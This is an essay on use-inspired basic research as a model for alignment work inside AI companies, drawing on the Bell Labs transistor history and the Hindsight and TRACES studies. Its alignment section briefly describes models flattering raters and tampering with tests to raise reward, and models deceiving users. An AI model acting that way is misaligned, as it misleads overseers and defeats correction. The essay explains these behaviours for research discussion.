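# Use-inspired basic research as a model for alignment work inside AI companies

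## Stokes's two questions and what alignment research is

Use-inspired basic research seeks fundamental understanding and takes its questions from a practical need. Donald Stokes, a political scientist at Princeton University, gave it that name in the 1990s and placed it in "Pasteur's quadrant", one cell of a small table. The usual example from industry is Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, where physicists invented the transistor while working on the network's long-term needs. Companies that build advanced AI systems now employ researchers to study how to keep those systems doing what people intend, and on its face the arrangement looks similar. Stokes's table is easier to understand alongside the older picture of research he was arguing against.

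### Bush's report and the linear model

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US wartime research office, what the government should do for science in peacetime. Bush replied the next year with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which the US National Science Foundation has since republished (NSF, 2023). He asked for federal money, mostly for basic research in universities, at about $10 million a year at first and perhaps $50 million after five years. Scientists wanted to keep the wartime funding without the wartime control, and Bush needed an argument for funding them on those terms.

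He built it on two claims. The first is that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". The second is that it is "the pacemaker of technological progress", because it builds up the general knowledge, which he called scientific capital, that every practical application must draw on. Together they imply that a government should fund curious people, leave them to choose their own work, and expect products later.

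The linear model of innovation turns this advice into a sequence in which basic research feeds applied research, which feeds development, which ends in production. It is unclear how much of the model Bush is responsible for. *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) calls its precise source "nebulous", and *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* (Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel, 2013) traces its roots to a much older habit of ranking mental work above manual work. But Bush's report did help the idea gain acceptance. Congress and the president rejected his plan for a single self-governing foundation and divided its duties among several agencies. This left the National Science Foundation, which opened in 1950, with the narrow job of supporting mostly pure research in universities, and so with good reason to favor the theory that technology comes from pure research.

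Bush thought companies were poorly suited to basic research because industry works under preconceived goals and "the constant pressure of commercial necessity". He allowed for notable exceptions, but thought even those could rarely match the freedom of a university. In an appendix to the report, a committee under the geographer Isaiah Bowman estimated that before the war industry spent roughly 5 percent of its research budget on pure research, while universities and endowed institutes spent roughly 70 percent of theirs.

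The report's best-known warning also comes from that appendix, not from Bush's own text. The committee wrote that under a "perverse law" of research, "applied research invariably drives out pure" when there is pressure for immediate results and no deliberate policies to guard against it. On the same page of the NSF edition, the committee also grants that the line between pure and applied research is not hard and fast, and that industrial scientists may approach specific problems from a fundamental point of view. Read with its conditions, the warning is about deadlines and management, and it leaves open whether a well-protected group inside a company could do basic research on the company's own problems.

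### The table

Stokes presented his objections in a December 1994 lecture, published in the proceedings of a fiftieth-anniversary conference, Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1994). In it he paraphrased the perverse law without its condition and credited it to Bush. His book, *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), came out a few months after his death. He mainly disputed the claim that basic research proceeds without thought of use, with Louis Pasteur as his main counterexample.

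Pasteur began as a crystallographer, and Stokes called that early work a pure voyage of discovery. In 1854 he became a professor and dean at Lille, in a district full of distilleries. Cavaillon and Legout (2022) recount in *Louis Pasteur* that local producers who made alcohol from beets were having trouble with fermentation and came to him for help. He took up the general question of what fermentation is and concluded that living organisms carry it out, which put him at odds with some leading chemists of the day, including Justus von Liebig. He also noticed that some of these organisms thrive in air and others only away from it, a distinction that microbiologists still use. Later, at the request of beer and wine producers, he put a microscope in a chemistry laboratory and identified the microbes that caused particular wine diseases. The same line of work led to pasteurization, a treatment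 that let merchants ship wine to England without it spoiling.

Some of this story is legend. Pasteur was not the first to link yeast to fermentation. Cavaillon and Legout, who compare his reputation with the historical record, name seven men who had done so between 1787 and 1854. This hardly affects Stokes's use of the example, which depends on where Pasteur got his questions and how far he pursued them. The record is reasonably clear on both points. A distiller's bad batches led him to a general account of what microbes do.

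On a line that runs from basic research to applied research, Pasteur belongs at both ends. Placing him in the middle would mean that he cared about each by half. Stokes therefore bent the line at its midpoint until the two halves stood at right angles. That gives two separate scales, one for how strongly the search for understanding drives a piece of research and one for how strongly considerations of use drive it. Pasteur is now a single point, high on both. Stokes saw no reason to treat either scale as yes-or-no, but he thought people like dichotomies, so he cut each scale in two. The two resulting questions are whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and whether it considers use.

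| | Does not consider use | Considers use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted a workable model of the atom and had no immediate use in mind. Edison, by contrast, wanted commercial electric light, and by Stokes's account he would not give his staff at Menlo Park five minutes to think about the wider meaning of what they found. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum, saw what physicists now call the Edison effect, wrote it in his notebook and carried on. Stokes credited the economist Nathan Rosenberg with observing that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed up on the effect.

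The lower-left cell also contains research worth doing. Stokes used it for the systematic study of particular things by people who want neither a general explanation nor a practical result. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes his example, the careful work on the markings and incidence of species behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. Stokes considered calling the cell "Peterson's quadrant" but decided that the example was too narrow. Others have kept trying to name it. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, an abstract for a 2026 physics meeting, proposes naming it after Enrico Fermi, for work that turns existing knowledge into a new use, which is rather different from the work Stokes placed there.

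### Two paths and a link

The table sorts research by its aims but doesn't show change over time. Stokes drew a second, less famous diagram to show this and to replace the linear model. It has two upward columns. The left one runs from existing understanding through pure basic research to better understanding, and the right one runs from existing technology through pure applied work to better technology. Use-inspired basic research sits between the columns, with arrows coming in from existing understanding and technology and going out to better understanding and technology.

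Stokes described the columns as "loosely coupled". Much of the time science advances with little help from technology, and engineers improve their machines by design and tinkering, without new science. Sometimes one column changes the other, in either direction. Klahr gives an example of each. Solid-state physics was used in the mobile phone, and practical problems with Edison's power networks led to abstract mathematics about the complexity of networks.

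Technology can also give scientists something new to explain, which the linear model does not account for. Irving Langmuir, who worked at General Electric, became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components the company manufactured. No scientist had seen such surfaces before they appeared in the technology. Langmuir worked out their physics, which advanced physical chemistry and won him a Nobel Prize. The same work laid the basis for patents that protected General Electric's market for years.

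Readers disagree about whether Stokes thought everybody should work in Pasteur's quadrant. Narayanamurti and colleagues, who also object that he kept the words "basic" and "applied", read him as arguing that science goes best there. Klahr finds no ranking of the quadrants in the book, and complains that later writers have added arrows to the table pointing to Pasteur's. The Columbia University lecture gives some support to both readings. Stokes did want policy to stress use-inspired work, but his reason was largely political. He thought the public would pay for science that solves problems, and that pure science in neighbouring fields would then get money as well. Klahr seems right about the table itself, because placing a project in Pasteur's quadrant only describes its aims. A project can aim at both understanding and use and still be poor science or answer an unimportant question.

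### Alignment research

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most frontier models of the 2020s are neural networks that grew out of language modelling. A neural network is a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. The developer first tunes these settings automatically on a huge body of text, until the program predicts well how a text will continue. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, and the model gets better at following instructions and at refusing some of them. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software.

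Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. The difficulty begins with the scores used in training, which are stand-ins for what the developer wants. A model can learn to raise its score without doing what the developer wants. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter them. If the reward for a programming task depends on passing tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. A person who reads the output carefully will catch some of this, but if the work is too long or too expert for anyone to check, people can't correct the system by marking down bad results. This is why the definition includes systems more capable than today's.

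Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour, often by examining its internal computations. Anyone who has a model can read every number in it, but must work out what the numbers mean. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model handles a false statement, then alter the pattern and see whether the answers change as expected. If such methods became reliable, they could help distinguish a mistaken model from one that is deceiving its user, which is hard to do from the answers alone. Other alignment researchers build tests for dangerous behaviour, or look for ways for people to supervise work they could not do themselves.

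In-lab alignment research is research by alignment researchers employed at companies that build frontier models. Three of the main such companies are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes also work on alignment, but a company's own researchers are paid by the company and generally have closer access to its newest models and to how it trained them.

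Each of Stokes's named cells contains some alignment work. Someone who wants to know how neural networks compute, regardless of any use, is in Bohr's position. An engineer who adds a filter to stop a chatbot from giving out a dangerous recipe, without asking why the model produced it, is in Edison's. A researcher who sees a model flatter its users and then studies how training produces such habits in general looks more like Pasteur at Lille.

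But Stokes's second question is only whether research considers use, and his table doesn't show who the user is. In his lecture he mostly took the user to be society. He wanted to combine scientists' judgements of what was promising with judgements of need backed by the White House, Congress and the country. Langmuir's case is different, since the components and patents belonged to General Electric. In Pasteur's case, it made little practical difference whether the user was the distillers or society, because the knowledge that helped distillers make sound alcohol also helped brewers, winemakers and, once the surgeon Joseph Lister had built antiseptic practice on the germ theory, hospital patients.

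When a company does use-inspired research, it matters whose needs set the questions. An AI company needs to make products that customers trust and to avoid scandals and trouble with governments. The public wants much of that too, but it also has a stake in dangers that no customer will complain about and in systems the company has not built yet. Where these needs coincide, work on the company's problems might advance alignment as work on beet alcohol advanced microbiology. If they differ, a research team could seek real understanding and serve a real use while neglecting the problem that matters most to people outside the company.

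## How the telephone network's needs led Bell Labs to the transistor

There is little doubt that the needs of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) prompted the research that led to the transistor. AT&T ran the US telephone network as a regulated monopoly, and Bell Labs was its research and engineering arm. The company had to carry voices over long distances and switch calls between lines, and it wanted better devices for both jobs.

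### What was wrong with tubes and relays

A voice signal fades as it travels along a wire. *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs* (Hoddeson, 1977) traces this problem as telephone lines grew from about two miles, between Boston and Cambridge, in 1876 to 2,100 miles, between New York and Denver, in 1911. In 1907 AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, decided to build a line to San Francisco, which could not work without a repeater, a device that amplifies the signal partway along. The company's engineers had a mechanical repeater with a vibrating diaphragm, but it distorted speech badly and favoured some frequencies over others. Frank Jewett, who directed the work, wanted something less sluggish than a diaphragm, such as free electrons, and asked the physicist Robert Millikan for young people who knew the new electron physics. Millikan sent Harold Arnold. When the inventor Lee De Forest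 offered AT&T his triode in 1912, Arnold improved it by pumping out more of the gas inside, and the line opened in January 1915.

A triode is a vacuum tube containing a heated filament, a metal plate and a grid between them. Electrons cross from the filament to the plate, and a small voltage on the grid controls how many get through, so a weak signal on the grid produces a stronger copy at the plate. This amplification made coast-to-coast calls possible, but tubes were large, expensive, fragile, noisy and short-lived. Lenfle and Petitgirard (2020), in *L'invention du transistor aux Bell Labs*, add that they used a lot of power, gave off a lot of heat and were hard to mass-produce. The network had amplifiers along all its long lines, which multiplied these problems. Telephone exchanges connected calls with relays, in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact, and these contacts were slow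 and wore out.

Mervin Kelly knew the faults of vacuum tubes firsthand, having run Bell Labs' vacuum-tube department from 1928 to 1934. He became director of research in 1936. According to *Potential factors in Bell Labs' intellectual progress, Pt. 1*, a set of notes on a history of the laboratory, he told the physicist William Shockley about ten years before the transistor that they needed a solid-state device, one made of solid material, that could both amplify and switch. Kelly knew what the device should do but lacked an adequate theory of the materials that might do it.

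### Kelly's programme before the war

The most likely materials were semiconductors, such as silicon, germanium and copper oxide, which conduct electricity less well than metals do. Some of them rectify, meaning they pass current more easily in one direction than in the other. Vacuum tubes rectified too, and they amplified once De Forest added a grid. Several people at Bell Labs reasoned that a semiconductor with something like a grid in it should also amplify. One of them, Joseph Becker, tried to embed a wire mesh in a layer of copper oxide. His colleague Raymond Sears remembered that he and the experimental physicist Walter Brattain told Becker this was the wrong way to go about it, and that Becker first had to understand how things worked.

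Kelly came to the same view. In 1936 he hired Shockley, who had just trained in the quantum theory of solids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He also approved a study group that met every week for more than four years to work through the latest books on the subject. Foster Nix, who helped organise it, recalled that the new physicists were told, "You do whatever you please". Lenfle and Petitgirard write that Kelly wanted a theory of semiconductors suited to AT&T's communication systems. These accounts can both be right, because Kelly had picked people whose own interests were close to the company's problem and so could leave them alone.

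Understanding still came slowly. In 1939 Shockley and Brattain tested a sandwich of copper and copper oxide laid out like a triode. It did not work, and nobody could explain why.

The more useful lead came from the military. According to *The Transistor, Part 2* (2018), the US Navy gave Bell Labs a contract in 1938 for radar at wavelengths too short for tubes to receive well. An engineer, George Southworth, searched Manhattan's radio shops for an old-fashioned crystal detector, found that it worked better than a tube but inconsistently, and asked the electrochemist Russell Ohl to make such detectors more uniform. Ohl thought purer silicon would help. Two Bell metallurgists, Jack Scaff and Henry Theuerer, melted some, and in 1939 or 1940 (the accounts differ) one of their ingots cooled into two regions with different electrical properties. When light fell on the boundary, the silicon produced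 a voltage so much larger than any Brattain had seen that he half suspected a practical joke.

### The 1945 group and its choice of materials

During the war, researchers working on radar at Bell Labs, Purdue University and elsewhere learned to purify silicon and germanium reliably. Metallurgists also learned to dope the crystals, adding a measured trace of another element to change what carries the current. In an n-type crystal, most of the carriers are electrons, which are negative. In a p-type crystal, most are holes, places where an electron is missing, which move like positive charges. Every crystal also contains a few carriers of the scarcer kind, called minority carriers, which physicists almost entirely ignored until the end of 1947.

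Accounts differ on who started the peacetime programme. Hoddeson dates its formal authorisation to January 1945, after years of discussion between Kelly and Oliver Buckley, the laboratory's president. Nelson (1962), an economist at the RAND Corporation, gives more credit to Shockley, who pressed Kelly and others in the summer of 1945 to intensify work on solids. His paper, *The Link Between Science and Invention*, is the closest study of how Bell Labs chose this research. The two accounts are broadly compatible if Kelly already had the plan and Shockley supplied the enthusiasm.

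Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan led the new solid-state group. Kelly had seen how quickly physicists, engineers and metallurgists made progress together at MIT's wartime radar laboratory and wanted the same mix of people. The semiconductor subgroup included Brattain, the theorist John Bardeen, another experimental physicist, a physical chemist and a circuit expert. Nelson puts the whole solid-state group's budget at roughly half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, of whom probably fewer than half worked on semiconductors.

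The people who approved the group expected better rectifiers and better heat- and light-sensitive devices. Shockley strongly believed he could also make an amplifier, but several colleagues were less hopeful. Nelson thinks this range of possible results made the project attractive, since the investment did not depend on any one device succeeding.

The group concentrated on germanium and silicon partly because the existing theory was simpler and more reliable for crystals of elements than for compounds such as copper oxide. The other reason was that Bell's metallurgists could now make both elements very pure and dope them to specification, so experimenters could compare a real crystal with the theoretical one. The choice was luckier than anyone knew at the time because, as Lenfle and Petitgirard point out, minority carriers produce the most unexpected effects in purified germanium and silicon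 but play only a secondary part in copper oxide.

### A failed amplifier becomes a physics question

In April 1945 Shockley proposed a different kind of amplifier, in which a charged metal plate would sit near a thin film of semiconductor without touching it. The plate's electric field should draw charge carriers into the film or push them out, making it conduct better or worse. A weak signal on the plate would then control a strong current through the film. Shockley calculated that this field-effect device would amplify.

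Shockley's field-effect amplifier did not work when tested. Nelson dates the tests to 1946 and 1947, but *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997), which draws on the laboratory notebooks, dates the first ones to May and June 1945. That June, Shockley calculated that any effect must be at least 1,500 times smaller than theory predicted. In some experiments, even the direction of the change was wrong.

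Shockley asked Bardeen, who arrived in October, to check the calculations. Bardeen found no mistake, and by March 1946 he had an explanation. He suggested that electrons the field drew to the semiconductor's surface became trapped there in what he called surface states. Trapped electrons cannot carry current, and they shield the interior from the field, so even a strongly charged plate had little effect on the bulk of the crystal.

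Shockley asked Bardeen and Brattain to find out whether surface states existed and how they behaved, rather than have the group keep trying new films and shapes in the hope that one would work. Edison had dropped his anomaly, but Bell's physicists were able to spend about eighteen months studying theirs. Trying to build an amplifier had led them to ask what happens to electrons at the surface of a crystal. Nelson reports that Bardeen and Brattain found this question extremely exciting as science. It was worth answering even if no amplifier followed, because surface states also explained some puzzling behaviour where metals touch semiconductors.

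### Two transistors

On 17 November 1947, Brattain followed a suggestion by the chemist Robert Gibney and found that dipping the semiconductor in an electrolyte, a liquid that conducts electricity, neutralised the surface states. Four days later, he and Bardeen got some amplification from a piece of silicon with a drop of electrolyte and a metal point on its surface, though the device worked badly at higher frequencies. On 8 December, they replaced the silicon with a type of germanium that the Purdue group had developed for radar. The power gain rose to 330, but only when they applied a negative voltage to the drop instead of the positive one they had expected to need.

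Brattain then tried to replace the drop with a gold plate. He believed a thin layer of oxide separated the gold from the germanium, but the two were touching because of a slip in his procedure. On 15 December he and Bardeen saw that the gold still influenced the current at a nearby metal point, again when the voltage was the opposite of what they expected. This suggested to Bardeen that holes were flowing from the gold into the germanium and on to the point. If so, two contacts very close together should amplify a signal. Brattain wrapped gold foil round the edge of a plastic wedge, slit the foil along the edge to make two contacts, and pressed it onto the crystal. This device, the point-contact transistor, worked the next day, and on 23 December Bell's managers listened to amplified speech through headphones.

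Theory deserves only part of the credit for that last month. Bardeen's idea of surface states led him and Brattain to the right experiments, but from then on they moved fast and often didn't understand what they saw. Nelson fairly summarizes that they were trying to make an amplifier and found one that worked on a different principle from the one they had in mind.

Shockley was pleased for the group but unhappy that he was not one of the inventors. On New Year's Eve he worked alone on a design in a Chicago hotel room, and on 23 January 1948 he wrote down a better one, the junction transistor. It has a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers, and a small voltage on the middle layer lets a large current of electrons flow across it. Electrons are minority carriers in p-type material, so the design depended on minority carriers being able to cross the body of a crystal. But Bardeen and Brattain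 still thought the holes in their device stayed in a thin layer at the surface.

John Shive, another Bell physicist, unknowingly settled the matter at an internal meeting on 18 February. He described a working transistor with its two contacts on opposite faces of a germanium wedge, where the crystal was only a tenth of a millimetre thick. The holes must have been going straight through the germanium. Shockley, who had told nobody in the group except his assistant about the January design, then presented it and used it to explain Shive's result. Bell Labs announced the transistor on 30 June 1948, and Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956.

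### From a working model to a usable device

Technicians made each early transistor by hand, and a slammed door could change how it performed. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) reports that Bell Labs called something an innovation only after the company had designed, made and deployed it at scale. By that definition, the transistor of December 1947 was only an invention.

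Early in 1948 Bell Labs set up a separate development group under Jack Morton to improve the point-contact transistor, find uses for it and make enough of them for tests. By 1950 more people worked on development than on research, and Nelson says the laboratory eventually spent more on this work than on the research that produced the invention. Even so, the point-contact transistor had almost no commercial effect in its first ten years. AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, was the only firm that seriously tried to make it in quantity, and AT&T used it in direct dialling from 1952. The semiconductor industry grew from the junction transistor instead.

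A junction transistor works only if enough minority carriers cross it before they disappear. Too few did in the films Shockley's group used, which were made up of many small crystals. Gordon Teal, a colleague, knew that the carriers lasted 20 to 100 times longer in a single crystal. He tried to persuade Shockley to use single crystals, but Shockley ignored him. Morton listened, and late in 1949 gave Teal what Riordan and Hoddeson call "a modicum of support". Teal had built a machine with John Little that pulled single crystals out of molten germanium. Teal and the chemist Morgan Sparks modified it to dope the crystal as it grew, and in April 1950 they made the first practical junction transistor.

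Nelson mentions the crystal-pulling method but not Shockley's refusal. He writes that the research, development and metallurgy groups all increased their work on crystals once the new design required it. In the later, less flattering account, Shockley, the best semiconductor theorist at Bell Labs, misjudged what his own invention needed. Teal got his chance because a manager with a different job, making transistors that worked reliably, had his own funds to give him.

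### What Nelson found about the choice of problems

Nelson wanted to know how a company should choose basic research when nobody can predict the results. He used published histories, laboratory records, letters and conversations with Bell's scientists and managers. He found no sign that anyone had listed the research options and chosen the best by calculation. Managers decided which fields to staff, and the scientists chose their problems within those fields as they learned more. He thought central planning would have failed because nobody could see the path to the junction transistor until the surface experiments had drawn attention to minority carriers.

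Nelson recommends choosing research for its scientific promise, within fields where the company's technology stands to gain, and he thinks Bell Labs roughly did this. James Fisk, the laboratory's president when Nelson wrote, told him "there is no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". Nelson argues more carefully that major advances in understanding tend to have many uses, but that few people can predict which. A company with a wide range of products can therefore expect to benefit from some of those uses, and would be wrong to justify the research by a single device. A company with a narrow range can't expect this, and he thinks basic research makes little sense for many firms.

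He gives two reasons for leaving the detailed choices to scientists. Researchers often sense which line of work is promising before they can explain it well enough to convince a manager. Freedom also helped Bell recruit. Its salaries were not especially high for industry, but it attracted people who would not have worked in any other company's laboratory.

This freedom had limits, and the company enforced them mainly through hiring. Bell Labs employed no geneticists and few organic chemists. A scientist who drifted into a field of no interest to AT&T could continue for a while, though not as long if he was young or new, but eventually his managers would ask him to come back or leave. They even asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from the Milky Way, to change his line of research. His work had great value for astronomers but very little for a telephone company, so his case shows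 that a company's needs can exclude valuable research even when its scientists are unusually free.

The researchers worked in the same building as the development and systems engineers and held joint seminars with them, though Nelson suspected that informal contact did more to keep the scientists aware of what the network needed. The laboratory also protected research from the engineers' problems. Scientists could build a simple working model of a device but were discouraged from going further, which is why Morton's group took over the transistor. Nelson says the scientists helped one another freely, without a planned division of labour, but admits he could not find many specific examples. Later historians found some, such as the lunch on 8 December where the idea of switching to germanium came up as Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley talked, but they also found that Shockley had kept his best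 idea to himself for nearly a month.

Nelson's evidence is weaker in two places. He describes the laboratory's policies around 1960, relying partly on its managers' accounts, and he himself noticed that people at Bell liked to stress how fundamental their research was. Kelly may have run things differently in 1945. The record of the group's aims is also mixed. Nelson writes that the early project reports gave the advancement of knowledge as their purpose and did not mention amplifiers, but soon afterward he says they listed devices as examples of possible benefits. Lenfle and Petitgirard hold that the practical goal of an amplifier for telephony guided the group throughout. The amplifier was probably Shockley's and Kelly's aim for longer than it was the project's official aim.

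### The myth of the isolated laboratory

Popular accounts have often made the work sound more like pure research than Nelson did. Physics Today's *New York Times profiles Bell Labs ivory tower with a factory downstairs* describes an article in which the writer Jon Gertner says the inventors of the transistor, the laser and the solar cell were seeking understanding, not profits. Physics Today's *Walter Isaacson finds innovation lessons in the Bell Labs story* quotes Isaacson, a biographer, using the transistor to illustrate the linear model. The order of events doesn't support him. Kelly wanted a replacement for the tube before anyone knew the physics it would require, a failed device prompted the theory of surface states, and physicists grasped the importance of minority carriers only when they had to explain a working transistor.

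Lenfle (2019), in *'Out of the dusty labs'. Really?*, calls the idea of isolated research at Bell Labs a myth, and the history he wrote with Petitgirard gives good reason to agree. The group started from a quantum theory of semiconductors that the British physicist Alan Wilson had published in 1931. Shockley had come from MIT, and Bardeen had studied at Princeton. The germanium that was decisive in December 1947 existed because Purdue had needed radar detectors during the war. Bell Labs added a great deal, but it was building on several other people's programmes.

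Researchers at Purdue came close to finding the transistor effect themselves. Early in 1947 a graduate student there, Ralph Bray, noticed that germanium's resistance near a metal point with a strong positive voltage was much lower than theory predicted. This happened because holes were entering the crystal, but he did not realise it. In January 1948, during the six months when Bell Labs kept the transistor secret, Bray's colleague Seymour Benzer met Brattain at a physics conference in New York and remarked that someone ought to put a second point contact down close to the first. Brattain agreed that it would be a very good experiment and walked away. Bell Labs depended on open exchange with universities, but it shared less than it received while the transistor was secret.

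Lenfle and Le Masson (2025), in *Back to the future of industrial research*, extend the argument to General Electric and DuPont. In each company they find two-way links between research, corporate strategy, product development and outside science, and they attribute the success of the research to those links. But they examined only companies whose research succeeded, so it is hard to know whether the links explain the success or whether most large laboratories had them.

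Kelly's group worked on the company's problem without company deadlines, and for about two years nobody pressed it for practical results. This freedom seems to have mattered. Buckley wrote in 1949 that a director of research should shield scientists from "demands of immediate operating needs" while keeping them in contact with whatever was essential to their work. Bowman's committee had attached a similar condition to its warning that applied research drives out pure.

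### How much one case can prove

Nelson warned that generalising from a single case is hazardous. The transistor shows that a company can take a question from its own operations, let scientists pursue it into basic physics, and get both a product and an advance in knowledge. This does not refute Bush, whose doubts about industry allowed for such exceptions. It also does not show how often the arrangement works. Historians study this group because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the groups at Bell Labs or elsewhere that had the same freedom and produced little. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* observes that people can cite the laboratory to support almost any view of research, including opposite ones.

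We also can't separate the causes of Bell's success using one case. The group had exceptional people, materials left over from the war, a patient director and, as Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* stresses, a parent company with stable funding under government regulation. The closest comparison is Purdue. Nelson thought the decisive difference was that Bell had scientists who wanted to build a device, which is plausible because someone looking for an amplifier is more likely to recognise one. But Purdue also lacked Bardeen's work on surface states, and Riordan and Hoddeson think Purdue might well have invented the transistor first if its physicists had interpreted their own measurements correctly, in which case the transistor would now be a standard argument for university research.

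The transistor was also easy to test. Anyone could tell whether the device amplified, and the managers who put on the headphones in December 1947 didn't need to understand the theory of holes to judge it. A research group whose practical goal is the safe behaviour of systems that do not exist yet has no such test of whether its work is succeeding.

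## Evidence from other research programmes on tying science to a use

In the 1960s two US government agencies studied groups of technologies rather than single cases such as the transistor. Each agency traced the technologies back to the research behind them and asked what the researchers had been trying to do. The Defense Department concluded that almost all of the useful research had been done to meet a military need. The National Science Foundation (NSF) concluded that every technology in its study originated in research done with no use in view.

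### Project Hindsight

The Defense Department began its full study in 1965 to find out how far new weapons depended on the research it was paying for. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missile, two sea mines, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope. Most had a predecessor that did roughly the same job, so teams of scientists and engineers looked for science or technology in the new system that the older one lacked. They asked the people who had used each advance where they got it, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached whoever had the idea first.

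The teams called each step an event, meaning a new idea together with the work of testing it. They documented 710 events and thought a fuller search might have found two or three times as many. They mostly ignored anything before 1945, but accepted some science from as early as 1935.

They classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. They also distinguished directed research, in which scientists start from somebody's problem and report their results to that person, from undirected research, in which scientists start from a phenomenon they have observed and report to other scientists. In 98 percent of the science events, the scientists seemed to have been thinking mainly of a practical problem, which leaves one or two events in the whole study for undirected research.

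The department also compared these results with spending. Between 1945 and 1963, it had spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion. If all research were equally likely to end up in a weapon, roughly 40 percent of the events should have come from that other spending, but military money had paid for about 95 percent of them, directly or indirectly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the other research was never meant for weapons. A study of new medicines would presumably have found that the Defense Department contributed very little.

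The findings about how the research was done are more useful. Sixty-one percent of the events came from work aimed at a specific military system, and another 27 percent from work aimed at a more general technical need. But the engineers who had the problem seldom solved it, and the researchers usually took the technical initiative. Many different systems used the same four bodies of science: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion, and the transistor with its related components. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail where design engineers were stuck. Bell Labs had organised its research in much the same way.

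Programmes did especially well when they had definite goals and allowed several routes to them. The Air Force's Navaho missile programme set generous technical targets and let researchers explore different kinds of guidance and engine at once, and engineers later used the results in many other weapons. Experts were poor at predicting which route would work. In a sample of important scientific contributions that the teams studied closely, the successful researcher had often disagreed with colleagues about the approach, left the group and found new funding elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering took this as a reason to keep several sources of funding in every field.

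### TRACES

The NSF's remit gave it an obvious interest in a different answer. In response to Hindsight's early results, it sponsored IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers traced five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them).

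The IIT Research Institute sorted the events behind each of five innovations into three classes. Non-mission research sought knowledge without special regard for its application. Mission-oriented research gathered information for a specific application before anyone had built a prototype. The third class covered prototypes and engineering. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission research. Some of this research dated from the 1850s, but it was most frequent between twenty and thirty years before the innovation. The institute concluded that non-mission research provided the starting point for the later work in all five cases.

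### Why the two studies disagree

The usual explanation, that Hindsight didn't look back far enough, has some merit. Hindsight itself reported that the results of directed basic research reached weapons about nine years after the idea, while some undirected research took twenty years or more. The engineers also relied heavily on older science they had learned as students, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which Hindsight's teams did not count.

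But the difference in period can't account for most of the gap. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission, and about 30 percent of those, or 21, took place within the twenty years before the innovation. Even if the other 30 events all fell within those twenty years, non-mission research would account for about 41 percent of the events in that period, compared with well under 1 percent for undirected science in Hindsight.

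The choice of technologies probably explains more. Hindsight's teams mostly compared a new weapon with an older one of the same kind. Moving from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50 separate advances, and no single one mattered much. TRACES covered new kinds of technology and followed each one only until it first appeared. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering admits that Hindsight's pattern would not hold for the first atomic bomb, which depended mostly on a few discoveries by Einstein, Fermi and other physicists. Undirected science therefore seems likely to matter more for a new kind of device than for a better version of an old one.

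Hindsight's method of counting also undervalued rare, large contributions. It counted the transistor as a handful of events, with no more weight than a better way of welding aluminium. The report defends this on the grounds that a transistor is of little value in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors are large and leaky. That is a fair point about one missile, but the transistor also made many other devices possible, which the welding method did not.

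Neither study had a separate category for use-inspired basic research. Hindsight's teams would probably have called Bardeen and Brattain's work on surface states directed research, since it began with a failed amplifier. A TRACES researcher who noticed how general the question was might have called it non-mission research. Each TRACES team classified its own events, with fewer detailed rules than Hindsight had, which left plenty of room for judgement. Hindsight's figures for motive are also uncertain, because they depended partly on what people remembered about their reasons years later.

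Some of the work that each agency credited to its own side may therefore belong in Pasteur's quadrant. If so, the two results are less opposed than they look. Scientists who knew about a practical problem produced most of the recent science in the weapons Hindsight studied, and they drew on much older knowledge that others had pursued for its own sake.

Both studies also worked backwards from successful technologies, so they can show where useful ideas came from but not what fraction of directed or undirected projects produced nothing useful. They counted only contributions to technology, so they don't show whether tying research to a use produces more understanding or less.

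### Studies that count grants

More recent studies start with grants and follow them forward, so they include the failures. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) linked grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to later patents, including patents that cite papers the grants had funded. They found no consistent difference between basic and applied grants in how likely patents were to cite the work. In medicine, at least, whether a grant is basic or applied seems to be a poor predictor of whether its results will be used.

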